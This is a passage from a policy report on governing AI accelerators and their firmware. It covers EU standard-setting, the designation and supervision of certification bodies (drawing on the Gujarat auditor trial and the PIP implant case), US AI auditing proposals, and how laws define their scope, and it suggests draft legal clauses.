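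In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also requires disclosure of minutes and participant lists. Her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, asked what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness. She issued her decision on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that she found no maladministration and that the Commission meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions. An Ombudsman cannot compel an EU institution to act, and CEN and CENELEC are private bodies outside her authority, so the membership list may well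 remain unpublished.

### The shortcut for late drafts

By autumn 2025 the AI standards were badly late. That October, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted measures to speed up the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls these measures exceptional and temporary. The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts who were already active to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments before the public enquiry. If the enquiry vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version of the standard. They aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026.

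There are good reasons to object to this. Choosing people who are already active favours employers who can pay someone to attend every meeting. The working groups also lose much of their role in negotiating the text, where civil society has had the most influence because it has no vote later. If a trade union finds a serious flaw during the enquiry, the standard may still take effect with the flaw in it. Companies will probably resist changing it afterwards because they will have built their procedures around the first version.

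CEN and CENELEC reply that they consulted the publicly funded interest groups and that the enquiry remains open to everyone. Delaying a standard also leaves companies to interpret the law themselves, and small firms are the least able to pay for advice. The drafting group seems easier to defend than the treatment of comments. CEN and CENELEC could have kept the group and still required it to correct serious errors before publication.

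In February 2026 the Commission had not yet cited any harmonised standard for the AI Act. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), from 27 November, still refers to the organisations "tasked with developing" them. Companies therefore appear to have drafts but no standard that gives them a presumption of conformity under the Act. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the EU Council's final approval in June of changes to the Act that give companies more time, postponing most duties for high-risk systems to December 2027.

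The Cyber Resilience Act is slightly further along. Its first supporting standard was published on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Publication by a standards body doesn't mean a standard has been cited in the Official Journal, so anyone who wants to rely on it should check there.

### Standards that no government requested

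Many of the standards used in an AI server never go through this process. Companies write them alone or in consortia, and the standards take effect when enough manufacturers build products that follow them.

Nvidia owns NVLink, the interconnect for its GPUs. In 2025 Nvidia began letting selected partners connect their own chips to NVLink, on its own terms. A group of companies including AMD, Google, Meta and Microsoft is developing an alternative called UALink. Its first specification, published in April 2025, allows for up to 1,024 connected accelerators. If manufacturers adopt UALink widely, customers could replace one designer's chips without replacing all the equipment around them. But Amazon and Intel, which belong to the UALink consortium, have also agreed to use NVLink in future products, so UALink's success is far from certain.

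Consortia also write the specifications that attestation depends on. The Trusted Computing Group publishes DICE, a method of deriving a chip's keys that is much like the H100's. DMTF, another industry body, publishes SPDM, which sets the format of the messages a device uses to prove its identity and report its measurements. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra, an open-source design for a root of trust that any chip maker can include.

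The choices made in technical standards affect what a regulator can later find out. SPDM specifies how a device reports measurements but leaves the manufacturer considerable freedom over what to measure. One chip might report every piece of firmware and every important setting, while another that follows the same specification reports very little. Both would satisfy a law requiring "attestation in accordance with SPDM", so the law must list what the chip has to report.

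The public has few formal rights over consortium standards. Nobody can lodge a formal objection, because there is no citation to withdraw, and the James Elliott ruling does not make these specifications part of EU law. Governments can still influence them by buying only equipment that follows an open specification, or by paying experts to join the consortia. One advantage of these standards is that DICE, SPDM and UALink are free to download, whereas harmonised standards usually cost money.

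Consortium standards can also acquire official status later. For example, the Trusted Computing Group's specification for a security chip in PCs became an ISO/IEC standard. In October 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the EU's standardisation regulation. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the new version would allow contributions from other standards organisations and, under certain conditions, wider use of outside specifications. This would let the EU use good existing work, but it would also give legal weight to texts written by people who had no obligation to the European public, so the conditions will matter a great deal.

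### The case for leaving it to industry

Most people who know how a chip's start-up process can fail work for companies that make or use chips. Without them, a public committee would write requirements nobody could test, or copy whatever the largest manufacturer told it in private. Engineers from rival companies arguing in the open are a better check on Nvidia than a civil servant meeting Nvidia alone. Companies also pay for most standards work, and they are more likely to follow rules they helped write.

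Consortia can also write standards quickly. The companies behind UALink announced their plan to develop one in May 2024 and published a specification less than a year later. A legislature would struggle to finish a first draft in that time and would have to start again when the technology changed.

Shared international standards also help trade. CEN and CENELEC's members, in 34 countries, must withdraw conflicting national standards when they adopt a European one. According to CEN-CENELEC figures from 2023, 35% of CEN's standards are adopted directly from ISO and 81% of CENELEC's are adopted from the IEC. A server maker in Malaysia can therefore design for much of the world at once. Small countries gain the most, because no chip designer would make a special version for them.

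Harmonised standards are also voluntary, which limits the harm from a bad one. A company with a better method can use that instead and prove that it works, whereas a bad statute binds everybody until the legislature repeals it.

This is a very strong case for letting engineers decide how to measure something, but a much weaker one for letting them decide how much risk other people should bear. An engineer has no special authority to decide how many wrongful rejections of job applicants are acceptable, or whether a foreign vendor may disable a hospital's computers. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) drew a similar distinction, telling Corporate Europe Observatory that settling technical details through standards has some advantages, but that private organisations should not decide about fundamental rights.

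The argument from speed also applies poorly to the European system. A European standard takes six years on average, and in October the Commission proposed cutting that to four. JTC 21 had existed for more than four years before CEN and CENELEC had to take emergency measures. Public involvement probably did not cause most of that delay, since the longest reported dispute was over an industry proposal.

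### Clauses for a draft law

A drafter should first decide which questions standards may not settle. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) recommends that EU law name areas where standards may not support legislation, such as defining ethical values or fundamental rights. For chips, a clause could read, "No standard may determine who holds a signing key or who may disable a device." The boundary will sometimes be unclear. For instance, a technical requirement that chips contact a server daily can give control to whoever runs the server without naming them.

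The usual fallback is for a public authority to adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications. Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to do this if, for example, the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. Complying with common specifications gives the same presumption of conformity as complying with harmonised standards. But Article 41 does not require the Commission to act, and in February 2026 the Commission said that, despite the delays, it had no plans to do so and might issue guidance instead. A stronger clause would require the authority to adopt common specifications within twelve months of a missed deadline.

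Having a public authority write the specifications itself would work only if it had enough engineers, and many governments don't. *Common Specifications*, by the Swedish trade board Kommerskollegium, warns of unresolved copyright problems, which could arise if officials reuse text from private standards, and of fragmentation if the EU extends common specifications to more laws before reforming the whole system. Even so, the threat is useful, because a standards committee has more reason to finish on time if it knows the government can write its own rules.

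Under the current EU regulation, a member country or the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard that turns out to be bad, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. The objector needs technical evidence and has to persuade the same institution that approved the standard. By then, manufacturers may have relied on it to make millions of chips. A drafter could let safety regulators and recognised public-interest groups object as well, set a deadline for the decision, and allow the authority to suspend the presumption of conformity for new products in urgent cases. Each addition makes the standard a less certain guide for companies, so the law should require the objector to identify a specific failure.

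A clause on membership could make citation of a standard conditional on a public list of everyone who took part in the drafting, "with their employer and any client who paid for their participation". Since CEN and CENELEC are private, this condition is probably easier to enforce than a direct order. They might respond by refusing the next request, which would force the government to write the rules itself. Disclosure wouldn't change who drafts the standard, but it would reveal when experts from several countries work for the same company. A further clause could limit how many people from one company can join a drafting group.

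Public-interest groups need money to take part in standard-setting. The European Commission gives average annual grants of €1.37 million to the consumer group ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental group ECOS, €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC and €1.65 million to the small-business group SBS. These grants total about €4.2 million a year and cover all fields of standardisation. None of the four groups can vote on the final text of a standard, and ECOS appears only to monitor the work on AI.

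A drafter could pay for full-time experts on each important committee and require written reasons whenever the committee rejects their comments. Funded groups may become reluctant to criticise the government that pays them, so the grants should last several years and not depend on what the groups say. The European groups also need seats at ISO and the IEC, where they have no automatic right to attend. In December, SBS and two other associations welcomed the aims of the October proposal but called for stronger representation for small firms (*Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation*, 2026).

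The simplest rule on access is that a standard gives a presumption of conformity only if anyone can read its full text free of charge. The standards bodies would lose income from sales, and the government would probably have to replace some of it. Where the text comes from ISO or the IEC, those organisations would also have to agree, and if they refused, the country might have to do without the international standard. Free access to final texts would help small companies and researchers, but people who want to influence a standard need to see it in draft, so the rule should also cover the version that goes to public enquiry.

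A law that requires compliance with a consortium's specification should name a dated version, so that the government decides when the requirements change. If the law instead refers to the specification "as amended from time to time", the consortium can change the law by changing its document. A dated version may contain a security flaw that the consortium has since fixed. To address this, the statute can let a regulator approve new versions quickly and allow manufacturers to install an urgent security fix while the regulator decides.

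## Choosing and supervising certification bodies

A technical standard protects people only if somebody checks that products follow it. Governments mostly leave the checking to notified bodies and other outside assessors, and the supplier usually pays the body that decides whether its product can go on sale.

### From the state to the certificate

The EU's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act use much the same procedure:

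1. Each member country names a notifying authority, which chooses and supervises the bodies based there.
2. A company that wants to assess products usually applies for accreditation, in which a national accreditation body checks its staff, methods and independence.
3. The notifying authority tells the European Commission and the other member countries that it wants to designate the company. They have two weeks to object if the company is accredited and two months if it is not.
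4. If nobody objects, the company becomes a notified body. A supplier can then hire it to assess a product. In one common procedure, which Springlex's *Annex VIII Conformity assessment procedures* reproduces, the notified body examines the product's technical design.
5. If the product passes, the notified body issues a certificate, and the supplier can sell the product throughout the EU.

Where the law requires an outside assessment, only a notified body can do it, according to *Notification* by the German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur. But the supplier can choose a notified body in any member country, and that body's certificates are valid in every member country. A strict authority in one country therefore gives its citizens little protection if another country designates a careless body.

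To keep notified bodies independent, the Cyber Resilience Act forbids them to tie their assessors' pay to the number or results of their assessments (*CHAPTER IV*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the relevant part of the Act). But a notified body still needs its clients to come back.

### How many bodies there are

The Cyber Resilience Act's rules on notified bodies took effect on 11 June 2026. By 8 September no country had designated one, according to cyberresilienceact.eu (2026), an independent guide. The Act requires member countries to "strive" to have enough notified bodies by 11 December 2026, and the association of accreditation bodies expected them to succeed (European Accreditation's *Workshop on the EU Cyber Resilience Act*). Since each designation takes months, the countries have probably missed the target.

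The figure for the AI Act is less precise. *Notified bodies*, a guide from the compliance vendor Standard Intelligence, put it at "only a small number" in early 2026. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some countries were late even in appointing the authorities that designate the bodies. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list, according to the European Commission's *Article 35*, and a drafter should take the current number for both laws from its NANDO database. Fewer bodies will be available for any given AI system than that number suggests, because countries designate each body only for particular types of system, according to the annex on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

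The shortage could become serious in December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full and most of the AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems begin. Suppliers under both laws will then be looking for many of the same engineers.

### Who has power over whom

Few people have the skills for this work. *Technical Competence Requirements* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, lists knowledge of the client's products, processes and business sector among the things assessors need. Most of the people who best know how a GPU starts up have worked for a GPU maker, and some will hope to work for one again.

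Assessors also depend on what the vendor shows them. Nvidia's firmware is mostly secret, so an outside body could hardly examine it without the company's help. A vendor that disliked a body's questions could answer them slowly, and the body would have to choose between waiting, refusing the certificate and asking fewer questions.

A notified body can do great damage just by being slow. If a designer brings out a new accelerator every 18 months, a nine-month wait for a certificate uses up half the time the chip is the designer's best product. EU law lets suppliers appeal, but appeals also take time.

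The law has to protect small suppliers from long certification delays and shield notified bodies from pressure by large suppliers. A start-up with one chip and little cash may not survive a long delay, while a company that provides a third of a notified body's income can threaten to go elsewhere.

### The Gujarat trial

The best experimental evidence on who should pay an auditor comes from factory pollution in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many factories to hire a certified auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help in 2009 and 2010. They divided 473 factories at random into two groups:

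| | Old system (240 factories) | New system (233 factories) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees (roughly $900) |
| Who checked the auditor | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of the readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

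A proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors who charged 24,000 were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at factories in the old system. They found that 29% of audits there had wrongly reported pollution below the legal limit, often just below it. Under the new system, false passes were 80% less common, which implies a rate of about 6%. Auditors who worked in both groups at the same time reported more truthfully in the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. Average pollution from factories under the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest ones, which faced the harshest penalties, cleaned up.

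The old system's safeguards did not stop false reports, because each factory could still look for an auditor who would give it the report it wanted. Auditors needed certain degrees, had to renew their certification every two years, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also strike them off for false reports.

### How far the result applies to AI

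The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial can't show which change mattered most. They found non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped, and they argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, random repeat tests do little good if a lenient auditor can still expect more business. A legislature that adopts only the cheapest change should not expect the same result.

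The trial also depended on a second laboratory being able to repeat the measurement. Paying assessors for accuracy therefore suits only tests on which two laboratories should agree, such as whether a chip refuses unsigned firmware or lets someone reinstall an old version. Laboratories may disagree in good faith on whether the vendor looks after its signing key well enough, and paying for "accuracy" on that question would mostly teach assessors to guess what the checker thinks.

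Numbers are another difficulty. Forty-two audit firms took part in the first year of the trial, many more than will be able to assess AI chips. Having few clients also makes random checks less of a threat. If each report has an independent 20% chance of a check, an auditor who files ten false reports has a

1 − 0.8^10 = 89%

chance that somebody checks at least one of them. With only three reports, the chance is 1 − 0.8^3 = 49%. To get back to 89%, the regulator would have to repeat about half of the assessments. That is expensive per assessment, but there would not be many of them.

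The factories were also small, with less than about $2 million of capital each, and had good reason to fear an honest report because the regulator could close them or cut off their electricity. Nvidia has much less to fear from a small country's regulator, so better audits there might produce better information without changing the chips.

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries. The size of the effect probably won't carry over to AI, but the direction seems much more likely to, because a chip certifier that its client chooses and pays has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Gujarat.

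### The PIP breast implants

Certification can also fail when the supplier deceives a large and experienced certifier. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. TÜV Rheinland audited PIP's quality system, and its approval allowed PIP to sell breast implants throughout the EU. In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had been filling the implants with industrial silicone.

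PIP became insolvent, so patients looked for someone else to sue. Elisabeth Schmitt had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, arguing that it would have discovered the wrong silicone if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices (Brick Court Chambers, *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case*, 2017).

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, ruled in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (February 2017) that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. But once it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court accepted that notified bodies exist partly to protect patients, but left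 national law to determine when patients can get damages from them.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2017) asked whether this had made the legal position less certain, because national courts apply different rules. Those courts had already disagreed about PIP. In 2013 a court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable whether or not PIP had deceived it, but all the German courts that had heard such cases by 2015 found it not liable, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. Litigation continued for years, so anyone relying on these rulings should check the later ones.

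A chip vendor could commit a similar fraud by showing the notified body one version of its firmware and shipping another. This should be easier to catch than bad silicone. The body could buy chips from ordinary shops and resellers, and compare hashes of their firmware with hashes of the version it had examined. But it would have to keep its own copy of the correct values, and the law would have to tell it to make the comparison, since the court declined to read such a general duty into the old medical device rules. (The EU has since rewritten those rules, and notified bodies now have to make unannounced visits to makers of higher-risk devices at least once every five years.)

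*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) examines how the choice of procedure affects what a law must demand of the assessment body. The PIP case shows why this matters. A body that audits a quality system needs staff who can read procedures and interview managers, but who may never open the product. If a chip law lets the vendor choose between a system audit and an examination of the chip itself, it should not treat the two certificates as equal evidence about the firmware.

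### The auditors that American companies have promised to hire

The United States has no general system of notified bodies for AI. It does have the White House's September 2026 accord with six companies, which is voluntary. On 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to dates for carrying it out. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

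| What each company has agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet and check compliance | January 2027 |

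The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before they have to set the standards the auditors would presumably check. Stan points out that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. None of the five commitments covers who receives the auditor's report. Each company will choose its own auditor and, unless the government arranges otherwise, pay it. That is close to the old system in Gujarat, except that auditors there had to report to a regulator.

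Nvidia's signature on the commitments could mislead people who buy its chips. The commitments appear to concern AI models, which Nvidia also develops. An auditor could therefore approve everything Nvidia does with its models without checking who can sign firmware for a hospital's GPUs.

### Whether evaluators need a licence

The main American bill on the subject, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require the largest AI developers to hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Commerce Department, to audit them. It would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026, and it was still with House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

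To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate. It would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so that the developer could not privately ask for changes first. The government could order an extra assessment to try to reproduce the findings, much as the colleges did in Gujarat. It would have to revoke the licence if models the organisation had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophic risks, unless the organisation could show that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception is well designed, because a verifier that finds a problem can best protect its licence by reporting it.

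In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that they would not need a licence and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point."

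Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legal language and left out some things the company wants in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes his statement and rejects it as missing the main criticism. Cimino promised to rewrite the part on state laws, which had drawn a separate complaint. According to Hashim, Cimino also suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other problems.

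One reasonable objection to licensing evaluators is that a government can refuse those who displease it, and so indirectly decide who judges its favourite companies and its enemies. Hashim, who is very critical of the draft, thinks it reflects Anthropic's experience of being a target of the executive branch. Licensing can also be slow to start, as the Cyber Resilience Act shows. The FRONTIER Act therefore starts the developers' deadline only after the government has licensed a verifier that can take on a client. This avoids blocking anyone but could leave the largest developers unverified for a long time.

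Supporters of licensing see it as more flexible than fixed technical rules. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing organisations to judge developers' safety plans instead of writing detailed standards into the statute. Fathom, an advocacy group, likes that competing verifiers could improve their methods and could lose their licences if their work proved inadequate.

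Evidence from Gujarat doesn't fully support either side of this dispute. As Bullock predicted, audits there sold for less than they cost to do properly, but the auditors all held the regulator's certification. A licence is useful mainly because the government can take it away. It does not remove the pressure to please the client, and the FRONTIER Act would still let developers choose and pay their verifiers. The bill forbids payment by results for a separate annual audit of whether developers follow their own safety plans, but it leaves the verifiers' conflicts of interest to later regulations. Having the regulator assign verifiers would improve either bill more than licensing alone.

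The FRONTIER Act also protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few organisations would take the work without some protection. The harms in question start at $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and no small auditor could pay for that. But immunity this broad would leave someone in Schmitt's position with no claim against a verifier that was merely careless.

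### Clauses on certifiers

The American bills deal with AI models, but a law on chips and firmware could use many of the same provisions. Each clause below answers a sign of failure that a regulator could look for in its own records:

| Subject | Possible wording | Sign of failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | "The regulator shall assign each application at random to a designated body that has the necessary skills and no financial tie to the applicant." | A body that passes nearly everyone keeps gaining clients |
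| Payment | "The applicant shall pay a fixed fee to the regulator, which shall pay the body the same amount whatever the result." | Assessments sell for less than they cost to do |
| Repeat tests | "The regulator shall have another body repeat a random share of tests, on products bought without the supplier's knowledge." | Results cluster just inside the limit, or products on sale differ from the sample |
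| Rotation | "No body shall assess the same supplier for more than five years in a row." | Reports hardly change from year to year, and staff move between the body and its client |
| Access | "The supplier shall provide the source code, records and staff that the body requests within ten working days. The report shall list every refusal." | Certificates rest on the vendor's own summaries |
| Liability | "A body that certifies a product negligently is liable to people whom the product harms, up to the amount of its compulsory insurance." | The body ignores warnings that a product is unsafe |
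| Withdrawal | "The regulator shall suspend a body whose results repeatedly fail to match the repeat tests." | Certified products keep failing later |
| Public fallback | "If no designated body can start within 90 days, the regulator shall arrange an assessment by a public laboratory." | Long queues, or only one body left |

Random assignment still helps when only two bodies qualify, since neither can win clients by being lenient. With a single body, the regulator has to rely on the fixed fee and the repeat tests. The fee should be based on the estimated hours an assessment takes, plus a margin. If the regulator repeats half of all assessments in full, it will need about 50% more money.

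Rotation is the weakest of these clauses by itself. Gujarat had a three-year limit, and factories moved from one lenient auditor to another. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation for company auditors, but Congress did not adopt it. Rotation also wastes knowledge, because a new team may need months to understand a vendor's firmware. It makes more sense if the regulator assigns the certification bodies and the outgoing and incoming bodies overlap for a few months.

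Vendors will object to the access clause because a stolen copy of the source code would help attackers. The concern is valid, and the FRONTIER Act's answer to it seems about right. The Act lets developers impose reasonable security rules, but these must be narrow, and the verifier must describe any important limit on its access in its report. For firmware, the certification body could read the code on the vendor's premises, on a machine with no outside connection. The body should never need the private signing key.

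The insurance limit in the liability clause is a compromise between the FRONTIER Act's immunity and ruinous damages. Insurers would also have a reason to examine how a certification body works before covering it. A national law should state who can sue and for what kind of negligence, so that patients or hospitals don't have to spend years finding out.

When there are few certification bodies, a regulator may hesitate to withdraw one's designation, because every supplier that relied on it would need a replacement. The AI Act reduces this problem by letting the body's certificates stay valid for nine months, provided that the national authority confirms there is no risk and another notified body takes over. This does not apply to certificates that should never have been issued. A chip law could copy these rules.

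A public laboratory makes the threat of withdrawal more credible, since suppliers would have somewhere else to go. It could also do the repeat tests, which would keep its engineers in practice between emergencies. Few countries could afford one for AI chips, but several could share one. A government could misuse the laboratory, for instance by delaying foreign products to help its own industry, so suppliers should have the same deadlines and rights of appeal as with a private body. The laboratory should not belong to the authority that supervises certifiers, because that authority would then be judging its own work.

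## Drafting the scope so that it reaches chips and firmware

Even a good certification body examines only the products that the law covers. The main laws on AI and digital products define their scope in four ways: by what a system is used for, what kind of product it is, who supplies it, and how powerful it is. A data-centre GPU with vendor-signed firmware is treated differently under each.

### By use: the AI Act

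The EU's AI Act applies to AI systems and general-purpose AI models. It defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A GPU alone hardly fits this definition, because it only does the arithmetic for the model that determines the output.

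Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name. These duties depend on what the system is used for. High-risk uses include selecting job applicants, scoring people's credit and deciding which emergency patients to treat first. If a company sells hospitals a triage system that runs on Nvidia GPUs, the company is the provider, the hospital is the "deployer", and Nvidia is neither.

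The Act reaches Nvidia mainly through Article 25(4), which covers anyone who supplies "tools, services, components, or processes" for a high-risk system. That wording is broad enough to cover a GPU and its attestation service. The supplier and the provider must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. But the supplier only has to help the provider meet the provider's duties, and none of those duties limits who may sign a GPU's firmware.

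Article 25(4) also leaves unclear how far up the supply chain it applies. Nvidia may sell the GPU to a server maker, which sells the server to a cloud company, which rents it to the triage company. Read literally, the article covers Nvidia, because Nvidia supplied a component that the system uses. Nvidia could fairly object that it would then have to sign agreements with thousands of companies it has never dealt with.

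The Act also lists as high-risk AI systems that serve as safety components in "critical digital infrastructure", but this entry does not cover the infrastructure itself, such as data centres. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, narrowed one part of the definition of a safety component. A component now performs a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so software meant only to optimise performance does not perform one. But a component still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property.

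One great advantage of defining scope by use is that the law applies wherever the chip is. If the triage company runs its system on GPUs in Virginia, the AI Act still applies because a European hospital uses the output.

### By product: the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network, even indirectly, including components placed on the market separately. A GPU connects to a network through its server, and firmware counts as software because the Act defines software as computer code. AMD accepts that the Act applies directly to microprocessors. The Act treats whoever markets a product under its own name as the manufacturer, so the duties for an Nvidia GPU fall on Nvidia, not TSMC.

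EU product law generally applies to each physical unit separately, so two identical GPUs can come under different rules. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the German security consultancy SCHUTZWERK, explains that products on the market before 11 December 2027 are subject only to the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties, unless someone substantially modifies them. A GPU sold the month before that date could therefore still be in use in the 2030s without ever having to meet the Act's main requirements.

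Under the Act, individual EU countries may not add their own cybersecurity requirements to the sale of products that comply with it. They may add requirements for products that public bodies buy or that particular organisations use, and they may restrict suppliers on "non-technical" grounds. A Dutch law that prescribed a stronger signature method for every GPU on sale would probably be invalid. A Dutch rule barring hospitals from depending on a signing key that a foreign government controls is more likely to be valid, although it would still have to comply with the rest of EU law.

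### By supplier: the Cybersecurity Act revision and the Anthropic case

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a new version of the Cybersecurity Act, which governs the EU's cybersecurity agency and its certification schemes. The proposal adds rules on non-technical supply-chain risks, such as a foreign government's power to make a supplier interfere with its own products. The Commission could identify "key ICT assets", the most sensitive equipment and software in critical sectors, and list high-risk suppliers connected with countries of concern. Operators in those sectors could then have to keep the listed suppliers' components out of their key assets. The proposal starts with mobile networks because the idea grew out of efforts to remove Huawei from 5G.

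The Commission could decide that data-centre GPUs are key assets too. But Nvidia would become a high-risk supplier only if the EU treated the United States as a country of concern, which seems very unlikely. So the proposal would restrict Huawei's accelerators, which few Europeans buy, but not Nvidia's, which nearly everyone uses.

The United States has already used this kind of power against an American company. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by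 the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

The appeals court's reasoning would apply at least as well to a chip vendor that signs firmware for chips it has already sold. The case also shows the weakness of defining scope by supplier. Officials choose which companies to list, so they can list one after a policy dispute and leave off a competitor with the same technical power.

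### By performance: export rules

US export rules identify advanced chips by their "total processing performance". For each length of number that a chip can handle, the exporter multiplies the chip's speed by the length in bits, and then takes the highest result:

performance = trillions of operations per second × bits

The H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The Commerce Department's main threshold, adopted in October 2023, is 4,800. Lower thresholds apply to chips with high performance for their area.

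A formula like this is easy to check but also easy to design around. Nvidia's H20 scores 296 × 8 = 2,368, just under a lower threshold of 2,400, but the US government still required a licence for it in April 2025. The 4,800 threshold also caught a gaming card, the RTX 4090, which scores about 5,300. Nvidia responded with a slightly slower version for China.

A rule that sets its scope by chip speed does not account for who controls the chip. It treats two chips with the same score the same way, even if only one owner can install a new signing key.

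### The GPU under all four

| Scope set by | The GPU | Its signed firmware | Nvidia's attestation service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use (AI Act) | Only as a component of a high-risk system | Only as a component of a high-risk system | Only as a service for a high-risk system |
| Product (Cyber Resilience Act) | Covered | Covered, as part of the GPU or as separate software | Covered if the GPU needs it for one of its functions |
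| Supplier (Cybersecurity Act proposal) | Covered if the EU lists both the asset and Nvidia | On the same conditions | Possibly, on the same conditions |
| Performance (US export rules) | Covered, at over three times the threshold | Not measured | Not measured |

The regulation that amended the EU AI Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 25(4), so nobody yet has to sign the agreements that article requires. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

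| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, general date | 2 August 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | 11 September 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses such as triage and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

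The Cybersecurity Act revision has no date because it is still a proposal.

### Is the GPU an "important" product?

The Cyber Resilience Act sets much the same security requirements for all products but requires stricter assessment for some. Makers may assess ordinary products themselves. *EU Cyber Resilience Act 101* explains that "important" products in class I need an outside assessor only if the maker does not follow harmonised standards or hold a suitable European certificate, while those in class II always need one. "Critical" products face at least the class II procedures.

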